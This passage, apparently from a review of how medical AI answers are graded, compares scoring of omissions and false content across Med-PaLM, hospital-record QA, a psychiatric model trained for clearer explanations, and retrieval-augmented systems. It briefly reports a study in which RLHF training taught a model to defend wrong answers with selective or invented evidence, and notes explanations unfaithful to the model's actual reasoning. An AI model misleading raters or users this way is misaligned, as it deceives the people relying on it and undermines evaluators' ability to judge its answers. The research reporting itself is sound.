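The anaphylaxis example shows how badly this can go wrong. Answer B told the patient to call an ambulance but didn't mention adrenaline, so it is correct but incomplete and gets 3 points. An answer that recommended both, but added that nobody outgrows a peanut allergy, would give the patient a much better chance of survival. It would get only 2 points, because some children do outgrow the allergy and the answer would therefore count as mixed. The answer with a tenfold overdose of adrenaline is also mixed, so it gets the same grade as the one with the harmless mistake.

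There is still a reasonable case for the usual order. A patient can ask for more after reading a true but partial answer, but can't tell a false statement from the true ones around it. This argument is good when the gap is obvious, such as when the answer ignores half of the question, but weaker when the patient doesn't know that anything is missing. Someone who has never heard of adrenaline won't ask about it. A doctor would notice the omission at once, so the right order may depend on who the answer is for.

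Some researchers build the order into their scoring rules. *Revolutionizing MASLD*, a review of AI in liver care, describes a scheme that gives 1 point if everything in the answer is true and relevant, 0 if it is all true but doesn't fully answer the question or includes irrelevant information, and −1 if anything is false. One perfect answer and one with a false statement then average 0, the same as two incomplete answers. The bone cancer scale has the same problem, because a comprehensive answer and a mixed one average 3 points. Researchers who publish an average should also publish how many answers received each grade.

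*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses a language model instead of a person as the grader, tries to account for how serious an error is. An answer gets half credit if it has exactly one of several listed faults, such as a missing warning sign, and contains nothing false. It gets no credit if it contains a factual error that could harm the patient. A harmless factual error therefore rules out both full and half credit but isn't a listed reason for a zero, and an answer with two minor omissions doesn't clearly fit any score. In such cases the grader has to choose a score without a rule, and different graders could easily choose differently.

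A two-step rating avoids ranking omissions against errors. In *Benchmarking large language models' performances for myopia care*, which tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard in 2023, three raters first judged whether each answer was accurate. They rated how comprehensive it was only if most of them had called it "good". *Evaluating the performance of large language models in sarcopenia-related patient queries*, on age-related muscle loss, uses the same method. The method saves work, but it can't show whether an inaccurate answer was otherwise complete and needed only one sentence corrected. To find that out, raters would have to judge omissions and false content separately for every answer.

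## Rating omissions and false content separately: Med-PaLM and questions about hospital stays

In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) had raters judge omissions and false content separately in answers from two Google models, Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM. Flan-PaLM was a general-purpose model. The researchers turned it into Med-PaLM by using 65 examples of good answers from clinicians to train a set of extra numbers that goes in front of every prompt, leaving the model itself unchanged. Both models are now outdated, but the results still show how much can depend on which fault a rater looks for.

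### The Med-PaLM rubric

The researchers used 140 questions from the public: 100 common web searches, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?", 20 questions about medicines, and 20 from the 2017 LiveQA contest. Each model and a panel of clinicians answered all of them. Nine other clinicians from the UK, the US and India then rated the answers without knowing their source. Only one clinician rated each answer, so the study could not measure agreement between raters.

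Two of the 12 items in the Med-PaLM rubric were "Does the answer omit any content it shouldn't?" and "Does the answer contain any content it shouldn't?" Raters who answered yes to either also marked whether the fault had great or little clinical significance. They separately estimated how severe the harm could be to someone who acted on the answer, and how likely that harm was. The other items covered scientific consensus, comprehension, recall, reasoning and bias.

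The paper's preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), breaks the results down by severity:

| Share of answers with | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing content | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Missing content of great significance | 19.6% | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Such content of great significance | 8.3% | 10.7% | None |
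| Any possible harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

Tuning cut omissions by two thirds, which brought the model close to the clinicians' rate. Inappropriate or incorrect content rose slightly, to about 13 times the clinicians' rate.

### Did false content really increase?

The rise in false content from 16.1% to 18.7% amounts to about four answers out of 140. The preprint gives margins of 2.9 and 3.2 points for the two figures, about one standard error each. The difference of 2.6 points therefore has a standard error of about 4.3 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 11. For omissions, the same calculation gives a fall of between 22 and 42 points, which is far too large to be chance.

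This calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both models answered the same questions. Comparing the answers question by question would be more precise, but the increase still wouldn't be statistically significant. Even if tuning had spoiled four good answers and corrected no bad ones, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.125.

In contrast, the share of answers that raters judged to show incorrect recall, such as "an irrelevant and/or incorrect fact", fell from 23.1% to 16.9% after tuning, though this change is also within the uncertainty. Because the two rubric items measure nearly the same thing, the safest conclusion is that tuning left the amount of false content roughly unchanged. The gap between Med-PaLM and the clinicians, however, is much too wide to be chance.

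Singhal and colleagues suggest that tuning taught the model to write more detailed answers, which leave out less but have more room for mistakes. This is plausible, but length can't be the whole explanation, because the physicians wrote shorter answers and raters still found fewer omissions and far fewer errors in them. A follow-up study, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), gives a median length of about 340 characters for the physicians' answers and 570 for Med-PaLM's.

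The harm ratings are harder to explain. Raters found content of great clinical significance that shouldn't have been there in 10.7% of Med-PaLM's answers, but saw possible harm in only 5.9%. So for at least seven of the 140 answers, the same clinician marked a clinically significant fault and no possible harm. Some of this content may have been irrelevant rather than false, since the item covers both, or raters may have used "great clinical significance" loosely. Someone who saw only the harm ratings would conclude that Med-PaLM's answers were as good as a clinician's.

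### Improvement or decline?

Suppose Flan-PaLM's answer leaves out an important warning sign, and Med-PaLM's answer includes it but gets another detail wrong. Comparing Med-PaLM's answer with Flan-PaLM's, a rater who cares most about completeness would choose "improved but not met", while one who can't accept a false statement would choose "reduced and not met". On the four-grade scale from the cirrhosis study, Flan-PaLM's answer would be "correct but inadequate" and Med-PaLM's would be one grade lower, "mixed". Neither rater has made a mistake, because each has to choose a single label and so must decide how much an error matters compared with an omission, which the instructions may not settle.

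For the 140 answers as a whole, it is fairly easy to work out how extreme a rater's view would have to be. Omissions fell by 32.3 points and inappropriate or incorrect content rose by 2.6. The overall change is a decline only if one answer with such content counts as much as 12 answers with omissions. For faults of great significance, the ratio is between five and six. Few doctors would weigh the faults like that in general, though they might for something like a drug dose. (Some newer rubrics set such weights in advance.)

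Med-PaLM also does better if an answer passes only when it has neither fault. At most 52% of Flan-PaLM's answers pass, because the other 48% have omissions. At least 66% of Med-PaLM's answers pass, and more if some had both faults. The exact figures can't be calculated because the published totals don't include how often the two faults occurred together.

Five laypeople in India also saw an improvement, rating 60.6% of Flan-PaLM's answers helpful, 80.3% of Med-PaLM's and 91.1% of the clinicians'. But people without medical training have trouble noticing a wrong fact, so their ratings probably reflect completeness more than accuracy.

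### Direct comparisons with physicians

The follow-up study tested Med-PaLM 2, a model from 2023. This time raters compared its answers side by side with physicians' answers to 1,066 questions and chose between them on nine points. They preferred Med-PaLM 2 on eight, including omissions, but physicians did better on inaccurate or irrelevant content. The trade-off between leaving information out and adding inaccurate or irrelevant content is much clearer here than in the comparison of two versions of a model, where it was uncertain.

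Med-PaLM 2's answers to the original 140 questions had a median length of 794 characters, longer than Med-PaLM's, but there is no sign that the extra length brought more errors. In the side-by-side comparison, raters judged that Med-PaLM 2's answer had more inaccurate or irrelevant content 18.4% of the time, and that Med-PaLM's did 21.5% of the time. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.12).

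Three physicians also rated each answer to the 140 questions with the old rubric. Their agreement was measured with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters who guess would use every category equally often. It was above 0.8 for ten of the 12 items and between 0.6 and 0.8 for missing content and unnecessary extra content, the two items at the centre of the trade-off. The high values for the other ten are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because many of those faults were rare. When a fault is rare, Randolph's kappa, like AC1, can be high even if raters tick boxes at random.

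### Omissions in newer models

More recent studies that score omissions and false content separately still find that omissions are the larger problem. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used 100 cases based on real requests from primary care doctors for specialist advice. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might take, and three physicians rated how appropriate each one was. Leaving out an appropriate action counted as an omission, and recommending an inappropriate one counted as an error of commission. The main results cover 20 general and medical models and four clinical tools that use RAG, tested into mid-2026. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

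That share is partly due to the scoring. A language model compared the answers with the list and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might not treat as part of the question. Instructions to be complete raised the general models' overall scores but lowered those of the RAG tools.

The two scores can also rank models differently. In *IatroBench* (2026), where a language model again did the grading, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harm from what it said, compared with 0.61 for Mistral Large. For harm from what it left out, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 and Mistral Large 0.86. Which model is safer therefore depends on whether wrong or missing advice is the main worry.

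### Three judgements about hospital stays

A statement about treatment can be medically sound but wrong about a particular patient. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* therefore distinguishes between what an answer took from the patient's record and what it added. The paper uses answers from 28 systems, mostly entries in a 2025 contest, to 100 questions about hospital stays. Each system received the question and an excerpt from a record, and had up to 75 words to answer.

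In *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) took questions from a health forum, found anonymised hospital records that could answer them, and made small changes to the questions so that the details matched. The records belonged to other patients because, they explain, no public collection contains both people's questions and their own hospital records.

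Three medical students from a pool of 26 rated each of the 2,800 answers, for a total of 8,400 ratings per criterion. A physician checked each student's first five ratings. The table shows how often the students chose each level, how often two raters agreed, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

| Criterion | Levels | Pairs agreeing | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | Yes, fully and directly (45.5%); partially or by implication (31.4%); no (23.1%) | 58.1% | 0.35 |
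| Uses the record | Yes, at least one statement has support (82.6%); no (10.0%); refutes, at least one statement contradicts the record (7.3%) | 76.5% | 0.22 |
| Uses general knowledge | Yes, in line with or neutral to the question (27.3%); no (68.9%); conflicting or incorrect (3.8%) | 62.2% | 0.16 |

By the raters' majority vote, 88.3% of answers used the record, but only 45.9% fully answered the question. At least 42% therefore used the record without giving what most raters considered a full answer. Answers that rated low on answering the question did so mainly because systems rephrased the record instead of addressing what the patient had asked.

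The system rankings show the same conflict. Systems whose answers had more word overlap with the relevant parts of the record, as measured by SARI, tended to rank higher for using the record (rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.66) but lower for answering the question (about −0.4). Averaging the criteria into one score would hide this conflict.

One question came from someone whose 88-year-old mother had received antibiotics in hospital after a head injury. According to the record, her oxygen was low, an X-ray showed she was developing pneumonia, and doctors started the drugs for that reason. One system said there was no information about whether the drugs were necessary, which doesn't answer the question. Another did answer, describing the drugs as a precaution after the head injury, but the record contradicts this.

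Soni and Demner-Fushman reviewed a subtler mistake on the same question by Llama 4, a model from 2025. It gave pneumonia as the reason, but added that the X-ray had shown low oxygen levels, which X-rays can't measure. The answer got a "yes" for answering the question despite this false statement. In another case, about treatment for swelling, the record supported everything Llama 4 wrote, but the answer was only partial because it left out that doctors had drained fluid from the patient's chest. A single grade of "partly right" would fit both answers, but it wouldn't show whether an answer needed a correction or an addition.

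### When only one rater sees the error

The X-ray answer also shows a flaw in the rubric. The record supports part of the answer and contradicts another part, so the answer meets the definitions of both "yes" and "refutes". The two researchers noted both in their review, but each student rating has only one label. This may explain much of the disagreement on that criterion. Pairs of raters disagreed 23.5% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases one rater had chosen "yes".

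The instructions may have made things worse, because students who followed their main worked example would have learned to mark a supported statement as false. The example gives the rating "refutes" to an answer that says a patient has viral meningitis, on the grounds that the record ruled this out. But the record describes the meningitis as "likely caused by a virus" and rules out only bacteria, herpes simplex and Lyme disease.

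On the first criterion, raters disagreed mainly about completeness. When the researchers merged "partially" with "yes", agreement between pairs of raters rose from 58.1% to 83.8%, and kappa from 0.35 to 0.55. About 60% of the original disagreements were therefore between "yes" and "partially".

Raters' agreement on this criterion was the highest of the three by kappa but the lowest by Gwet's AC1, calculated from the same figures. AC1 was 0.38 for this criterion, 0.51 for general knowledge and 0.72 for using the record. Most ratings for using the record fall into one category, which lowers kappa. Neither statistic shows whether raters agreed on the rare answers that contradicted the record.

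Raters chose "refutes" 615 times, but at least two of an answer's three raters chose it for only 101 answers. Those 101 answers account for at most 303 of the ratings, so for at least 312, just over half, neither of the other two raters chose "refutes". The same kind of disagreement applied to at least 62% of the ratings for incorrect general knowledge.

The reported rate of false content depends heavily on how researchers combine the ratings. By majority vote, 3.6% of answers contradicted the record. The rate was 14.0% under a statistical method that estimates how reliable each rater is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. It was between 15% and 18% when one rater's objection was enough to count an answer as contradicting the record.

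This matters less for comparing systems. On the first criterion, a ranking based on one rating per answer was almost the same as one based on all three, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A majority vote is a reasonable way to settle whether a single answer is complete enough, since that is partly a matter of opinion. But it works poorly for deciding whether a statement contradicts the record, because one careful rater may have noticed a sentence that the other two missed. The researchers didn't have anyone check these lone objections against the record, so it isn't known how many were right.

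## Better explanations with the wrong final answer: a psychiatric model before and after training

Singhal and colleagues published only totals for Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM, so their results don't show which answers got better and which got worse. Lin and colleagues compared a model's answers to each psychiatric question before and after training, and had clinicians rate the explanation behind each answer. They could then look separately at the questions the model got wrong both times, which comes close to measuring "improved but not met" directly.

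### How the training worked

The study's main model is Qwen3-8B, which anyone can download. It is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers without sending patients' details elsewhere. Lin and colleagues call their training method ClinMPO.

In the first of two training stages, the model learned to imitate answers to 7,112 psychiatric multiple-choice questions. In the second, reinforcement learning, it wrote several answers to each of the same questions, and a second model scored them. Training then made answers that scored above the average for that question more likely, and answers that scored below it less likely.

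This method ordinarily gives credit only for choosing the right option. ClinMPO's scoring model instead compared the whole explanation with the reference answer, using a rubric from five psychiatry experts. An explanation earned 2 points for each of five requirements: the cause of the illness, the symptoms, the examination findings, the alternative diagnoses and the treatment. It also gained or lost 1 point for clarity and concision, and 1 point for organisation and coherence. The rubric gave no separate points for the final answer, so an explanation could earn both presentation points and still lead to the wrong option.

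The scoring model learned the rubric from 18,569 examples based on 4,474 psychiatry papers. GPT-5 wrote the questions for these examples. Experts checked a tenth of the training instructions and rejected about one in six of those.

### A test made of hard questions

To build the test, Lin and colleagues gave 8,849 questions to 13 models. Questions that at least nine models got right went into the training set, and the other 1,737 became the test. Qwen3-8B chose the right option for 28.3% of the test questions before training and 32.4% afterwards. A group of 300 senior medical students averaged 30.9%. The example questions have between four and ten options, so guessing would score between 10% and 25%.

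The four-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because Qwen3-8B was one of the 13 models whose mistakes the researchers used to choose the test questions. A retrained version would therefore tend to score a little higher even if it knew no more psychiatry. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 31.0%, with only 23 fewer correct answers than ClinMPO. On three sets of non-psychiatric questions that the researchers hadn't filtered this way, ClinMPO raised the same model's accuracy by less than one point.

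Whether the model answered a question correctly before training also had almost no correlation with whether it did so afterwards. If there were no correlation at all, training would have corrected about 400 wrong answers and made about 330 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 71. About 840 answers would have been wrong both times. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues warned that an average change in accuracy can hide this kind of turnover.

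### What the clinicians rated

Three clinicians independently rated both explanations for a random 521 of the test questions. They used the rubric from the training, with a scale of 0 to 10 for accuracy and completeness and a score of −1 or +1 for each of the other two qualities. The table shows the average changes after training, grouped by what happened to the final answer. (The fourth group, answers that were right both times, matters less here.)

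| Final answer | Accuracy and completeness | Clarity and concision | Organisation and coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | +2.18 | +0.85 | +0.99 |
| Wrong both times | +0.42 | +0.91 | +0.24 |
| Right, then wrong | −1.88 | +0.38 | +0.25 |

Each of the five accuracy requirements is worth 2 points. Answers that changed from wrong to right therefore met about one more requirement on average, and those that changed from right to wrong met about one fewer. Answers that were wrong both times gained an average of 0.42 points, or roughly one extra requirement for every five answers.

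Their clarity improved much more than their accuracy. The average gain in clarity was 0.91 out of a possible 2 points, or almost half, while accuracy rose by about 4% of its scale. Even the answers that went from right to wrong became clearer and better organised.

The raters weren't told which model had written which explanation. The scoring screen called them "Model A" and "Model B", and the researchers randomised the order. But the two models wrote so differently that, after a few pairs, a rater could probably recognise each style and form an opinion of it. In the published example, the untrained model starts with "Okay, let's see" and wanders between the options, while the trained one goes fairly directly to its choice.

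The clinicians also saw the reference answer, so they knew whether the final choice was right. This makes factual errors easier to find, but it may also have affected the accuracy ratings, because someone who knows that the recommended treatment is wrong will look harder for faults in the reasoning. This may partly explain why the gain in the first row and the loss in the last are so similar in size.

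Agreement between the three clinicians was high. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.63 for symptoms to 0.89 for alternative diagnoses. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement, was 0.87 for clarity and 0.91 for organisation.

These figures measure agreement on each explanation's score, with right and wrong answers combined. Agreement could be much lower on which of two explanations was better when both led to a wrong answer, as in the earlier invented table.

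### Did the wrong answers really improve?

The explanations probably improved slightly on average. Both answers in this group were wrong, so a rater's knowledge of the right option can't easily explain why the second explanation scored higher. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right, since a question that most models and students miss is more likely than usual to have a faulty answer key.

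However, an average gain of 0.42 could come from many small improvements or from a mix of large gains and losses. Across all 521 questions, the clinical error burden (the accuracy rating reversed) fell in 48.94% and fell or stayed level in 77.73%. It rose in about 22%, or 116 questions. These counts include very small changes because the researchers averaged the three clinicians' scores. A question counted as better or worse even if only one clinician changed one judgement out of five.

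Lin and colleagues don't report how many of those 116 answers were wrong both times, but the number can be roughly estimated. If correctness before and after training was unrelated, about 100 of the 521 answers went from right to wrong, and about 250 were wrong both times. The answers that went from right to wrong lost nearly one requirement on average, so most of their explanations probably got worse. If 70 of them did, 46 remain for all the other groups, so at most about 18% of the answers that were wrong both times would have got worse.

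The average therefore hides some answers that belong under "reduced and not met", though it probably doesn't hide a large decline. The researchers could settle this by publishing how many explanations in each group improved, stayed the same or got worse.

The gain in clarity needs more caution, because the training rewarded the same quality that the clinicians later rated. The scoring model used in training also judged clarity more reliably than accuracy. In pairs where both it and the clinicians had a preference, it agreed with them 100% of the time on clarity and 71.7% of the time on accuracy, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The perfect agreement on clarity may be less remarkable than it sounds, because if the trained model's explanation was nearly always clearer, a judge who picked it every time would do almost as well.

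A better explanation doesn't prove that the model reasoned better, either. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations a model writes don't directly measure how it reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical models, found that the reasons given for correct answers were often less faithful to what had determined the answer than the reasons given for incorrect ones. So a model can explain a case more accurately and still choose its answer on other grounds, which might be why some explanations improved while the choice stayed wrong.

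### Can a clearer wrong answer do more harm?

In the published example, a therapist feels hostile towards a client because she reminds him of the wife he is divorcing. The reference answer is to consult another psychologist about whether to continue the therapy. Before training, the model switched between two other options, wrote "I'm a bit torn", and chose personal therapy for the therapist. After training, it identified the problem as countertransference, a therapist's emotional reaction to a client, and chose the consultation.

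In their notes, the clinicians criticise the first explanation for its hesitation as well as its mistakes. The model wrote that none of the options offered supervision, when the first one offered a consultation. But under the rubric, raters also deduct a point for "repetitive reconsideration", which is often an expression of doubt. The model was wrong on about seven in ten of these questions, so readers had good reason to want its explanations to express some doubt. Training made the explanations much more direct but cut the error rate by only four percentage points.

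Expressing doubt is most useful if the model does it more often when it is wrong, and models don't seem to be good at this. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, rewrote the answers that models were least confident in to sound uncertain. This helped raters no more than making every answer sound uncertain. Still, if a model is usually wrong, making all its answers sound uncertain would discourage a doctor from relying on it.

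Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training affects this kind of answer in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a small model with rewards based on human approval, then gave people three minutes to judge its answers to questions about a long text. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. With a different reward, based on people's general preferences between chatbots, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

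This risk should be lower for ClinMPO, because its scoring model had the reference answer and could penalise false statements. The rewards in Wen and colleagues' experiment came from imitating human judgements, including the mistaken ones. That experiment also used non-medical questions and people who were not doctors. But ClinMPO gave the same points for clarity whether or not the answer was right, so it did nothing to keep wrong answers from sounding better.

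Clear wording may not be what persuades people, though. Zhu and colleagues also had a model simplify explanations or put them into numbered steps without changing the answers. This made it harder for raters to tell right answers from wrong ones on school maths problems, but the effects were small and inconsistent on harder maths and general-knowledge questions. Training on preferences impaired raters' judgement more. For one model's wrong answers to the school problems, raters who saw the explanation caught 71.7% of the hardest errors before this training and 60.2% after it. All the raters in these tests were language models, so the results may not carry over to doctors.

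Doctors can be misled by what looks like evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them a model's answer with citations. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the answer, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing.

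The best evidence against the worry comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to no help or one of several kinds of help from GPT-4. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time if they saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses was far more misleading, with radiologists following its first suggestion 80.0% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning also raised overall accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help.

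A detailed explanation doesn't automatically make doctors accept a mistake, and may help them find it. But the 30.4% comes from only four cases, and the cases GPT-4 got wrong varied with the kind of help. Spitzer and colleagues also compared explanations with almost no explanation, while ClinMPO replaced hesitant explanations with confident ones. Radiologists might well have followed fewer of the wrong diagnoses if GPT-4 had written that it was unsure which diagnosis was right.

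Patients are probably easier to mislead because they have less knowledge to check an explanation against. In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people without medical expertise couldn't reliably tell a model's answers from doctors'.

The clinicians who rated ClinMPO had the right answer in front of them, so they were in no danger of being persuaded by a wrong one. A doctor using the model would not have that reference. To find out whether the clearer explanations are safer, the researchers could take the questions the model got wrong both before and after training, show both sets of answers to other clinicians without the reference, and ask whether they would act on them. If the clinicians accepted more of the answers written after training, the higher ratings would be a poor reason to call those answers improved.

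## Adding retrieved documents: which answers improve and which get worse

Lin and colleagues changed their model's answers by training it, whereas retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds documents to the model's input without changing the model. The natural comparison is with the same model's answer to the same question without the documents.

Retrieved documents can supply information that is missing from a model's own knowledge or more recent than it. In several studies, though, adding them made answers worse, and even where the average improved, some answers got worse.

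### Search, selection and writing

A RAG system searches a library of documents before answering. It usually converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and picks the passages whose numbers are most similar. This can turn up a guideline that wasn't in the model's training data, but a passage can resemble a question without answering it. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a search on whether poison ivy is contagious that returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character. The model Llama-3.1-8B included some of this material in its answer.

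The model then has to choose which passages to use. It may ignore a useful one or misjudge what a passage supports. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o's answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used that dose but didn't measure its safety.

Finally, the model writes an answer from the passages and its own knowledge. A good passage can correct a mistake or fill a gap, but a model that follows the passages too closely may leave out something it would have included without them.

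Errors can start at any of these steps. In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026), one rater sorted a system's wrong answers to exam questions by main cause. The search found no relevant page in about 36% of cases, and a filter discarded the relevant page in 20%. In 30%, the model had the right page but reasoned wrongly from it, and in 15%, its follow-up searches drifted off topic.

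### Better references but less accurate answers

In *Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation*, Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a public forum where eye specialists answer patients. GPT-3.5, now outdated, answered each question with and without ten passages retrieved from a library of about 70,000 ophthalmology documents.

The researchers checked the references by hand. With retrieval, the share of references that didn't exist fell from 45.3% to 18.8%, and the share that were fully correct rose from 20.6% to 54.5%. Surprisingly, the model still invented some references even though it was given ten real documents. Of its 277 references, 104 weren't among those documents.

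Ten raters (six medical students, three residents and a specialist) then scored the answers to 30 of the questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which answers had used retrieval:

| Human rating | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence attribution | 1.86 | 2.48 | +0.62 (p below 0.001) |
| Accuracy | 3.52 | 3.23 | −0.29 (p = 0.035) |
| Completeness | 3.47 | 3.27 | −0.20 (p = 0.178) |

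So retrieval made the supporting evidence better and the answers slightly less accurate. The fall in completeness could be chance.

The size of the fall in accuracy is doubtful, though. The 30 questions covered cataract, glaucoma and retina. With retrieval, the published average is 3.41 for cataract, 3.39 for glaucoma and 3.35 for retina, but 3.23 overall. An overall average can't be lower than all three of its parts, so at least one of these figures is wrong. If the three separate figures are right, accuracy fell by only about 0.14 points, nearly all of it on the cataract questions.

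The gain in references is easier to believe. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information*, seven specialist nurses preferred GPT-4o's answers with retrieval, and the biggest difference was also in the sources. A rubric that weights sources heavily will therefore favour retrieval even if the advice is no better.

### Following each required fact

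Kim and colleagues asked experts to judge every step as well as the finished answer. They used 100 patient questions from K-QA and 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, answered each question with and without 16 retrieved passages, which gave 800 answers.

The study used 1,924 "must-have" statements. Doctors had already marked those for the K-QA questions, and GPT-4o picked out those for the exam questions from experts' explanations. A medical student who checked seven questions agreed with 80.9% of GPT-4o's choices (kappa 0.55).

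Eighteen experts made 80,482 judgements. Nine medical students judged the search and selection steps, and nine residents or clinical fellows judged the answers. A second person repeated a sample of each task, and agreement is given as Krippendorff's alpha:

| Step | Judgements | What the experts found | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 30,784 | 21.8% of passages were relevant; 31% of questions got none | 0.76 |
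| Selection | 26,032 | 41.3% (GPT-4o) and 43.0% (Llama) of the retrieved passages cited were relevant | 0.93 |
| Writing: factuality | 15,970 | Answers free of false statements fell from 68.0% to 62.0% (GPT-4o) and from 39.5% to 38.5% (Llama) | 0.51 |
| Writing: completeness | 7,696 | Answers with every must-have statement fell by 2.5 points (GPT-4o) and 2.0 points (Llama) | 0.74 |

Retrieval therefore cost GPT-4o five "met" answers out of 200 and Llama four.

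GPT-4o's factuality fell by six points, a net loss of 12 answers, but the published percentages don't show how many answers changed in each direction. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation if 12 answers picked up errors and none lost them, but quite a plausible one if 30 got worse and 18 got better. Raters also agreed least on factuality, though the same person rated all four answers to a question, so a strict rater was equally strict with each.

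The most useful result concerns what happened to individual facts. The table shows how much of the must-have content the answers covered, according to the experts, with half credit for partial coverage:

| Passage supporting the fact | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
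| Not found | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

When the retrieved documents lacked a fact, the models became less likely to mention it, even though they had often included it when answering without documents. A document can therefore make an answer less complete even if it contains nothing false.

The top row probably overstates the benefit of retrieval, because a model that includes a fact is more likely to cite the passage behind it. Combining the first two rows, weighted by roughly how often each model cited what search had found, avoids this problem. The combined gain is about one point for GPT-4o and two for Llama, compared with losses of 1.7 and 7.3 points when search found no support. Search found support for only 40.7% of the must-have statements, so the losses applied to more statements than the gains did.

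Losing a passage can be even more damaging when the answer is a single fact. *RAGFlip* (2026) looked at general-knowledge questions for which a new search method missed the supporting passage that a keyword search had found. Across three new methods, the model answered 79 of these questions correctly with the keyword search's passages but got 76 of them wrong with the new ones. It got another 345 wrong even with the keyword search's passages.

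### Repairing the search

Kim and colleagues then tried two changes. The model first answered the question without documents, and the system used that answer as the search query. A filter trained on the experts' judgements then removed passages that looked irrelevant.

They tested this on published clinical cases from the JAMA journals and on hospital dermatology records, neither of which they had used to design the changes. The results below are all for Llama-3.1-8B:

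| Measure | Judged by | No retrieval | Conventional RAG | Modified RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, 45 JAMA cases | Answer key | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| Factual statements, same cases | Experts | 88.8% | 87.4% | 91.1% |
| Required facts covered, same cases | Experts | 42.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| Suitable diagnosis in the top three, 40 dermatology records | Dermatologists | 72.5% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
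| Severe or urgent diagnosis missed, same records | Dermatologists | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The accuracy figures come from multiple-choice scoring, and the other figures come from human raters. Accuracy rose by 11 points between the first column and the last, but coverage of the required facts rose by less than 3 points. More than half of the required content was still missing, so a correct final choice is weak evidence that the explanation would meet a reference.

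None of the differences between modified and conventional RAG in this table is statistically significant. Accuracy differs by three cases (p = 0.58). The researchers' test depends only on how many cases changed in each direction, and only one combination fits these figures, in which the modified version corrected eight of conventional RAG's wrong answers and made five correct ones wrong. By the same reasoning, the modified version gained a suitable diagnosis in the top three for six dermatology patients and no longer had one there for two others.

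On the full set of 1,278 JAMA cases, scored automatically, conventional RAG lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.3 points, so its apparent gain on the 45 cases was probably due to chance. The modified version raised accuracy by 5.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 7.9.

If the model's first answer is wrong, searching with it may return passages that support the mistake. In one child's case, the model first suggested parvovirus. The search returned passages about parvovirus and nothing about the correct diagnosis, a tick-borne infection called ehrlichiosis.

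The missed diagnoses in the dermatology records are the most worrying result. Better search put more suitable diagnoses on the list, but a severe or urgent one was still missing for six patients. It isn't clear whether they were the same six each time. Two residents made these ratings, and a senior dermatologist settled their disagreements, which were fairly common (kappas of 0.50 and 0.45 on the two questions they answered). Forty records are too few to rule out a modest increase or decrease in missed diagnoses.

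### When the documents lack the answer

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of giving Llama 3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B excerpts from American, European and World Health Organization guidelines on HIV. Both models answered each of the 63 questions five times. With the excerpts, they scored slightly lower on comprehension, reasoning and knowledge, but their scores for potential harm didn't change.

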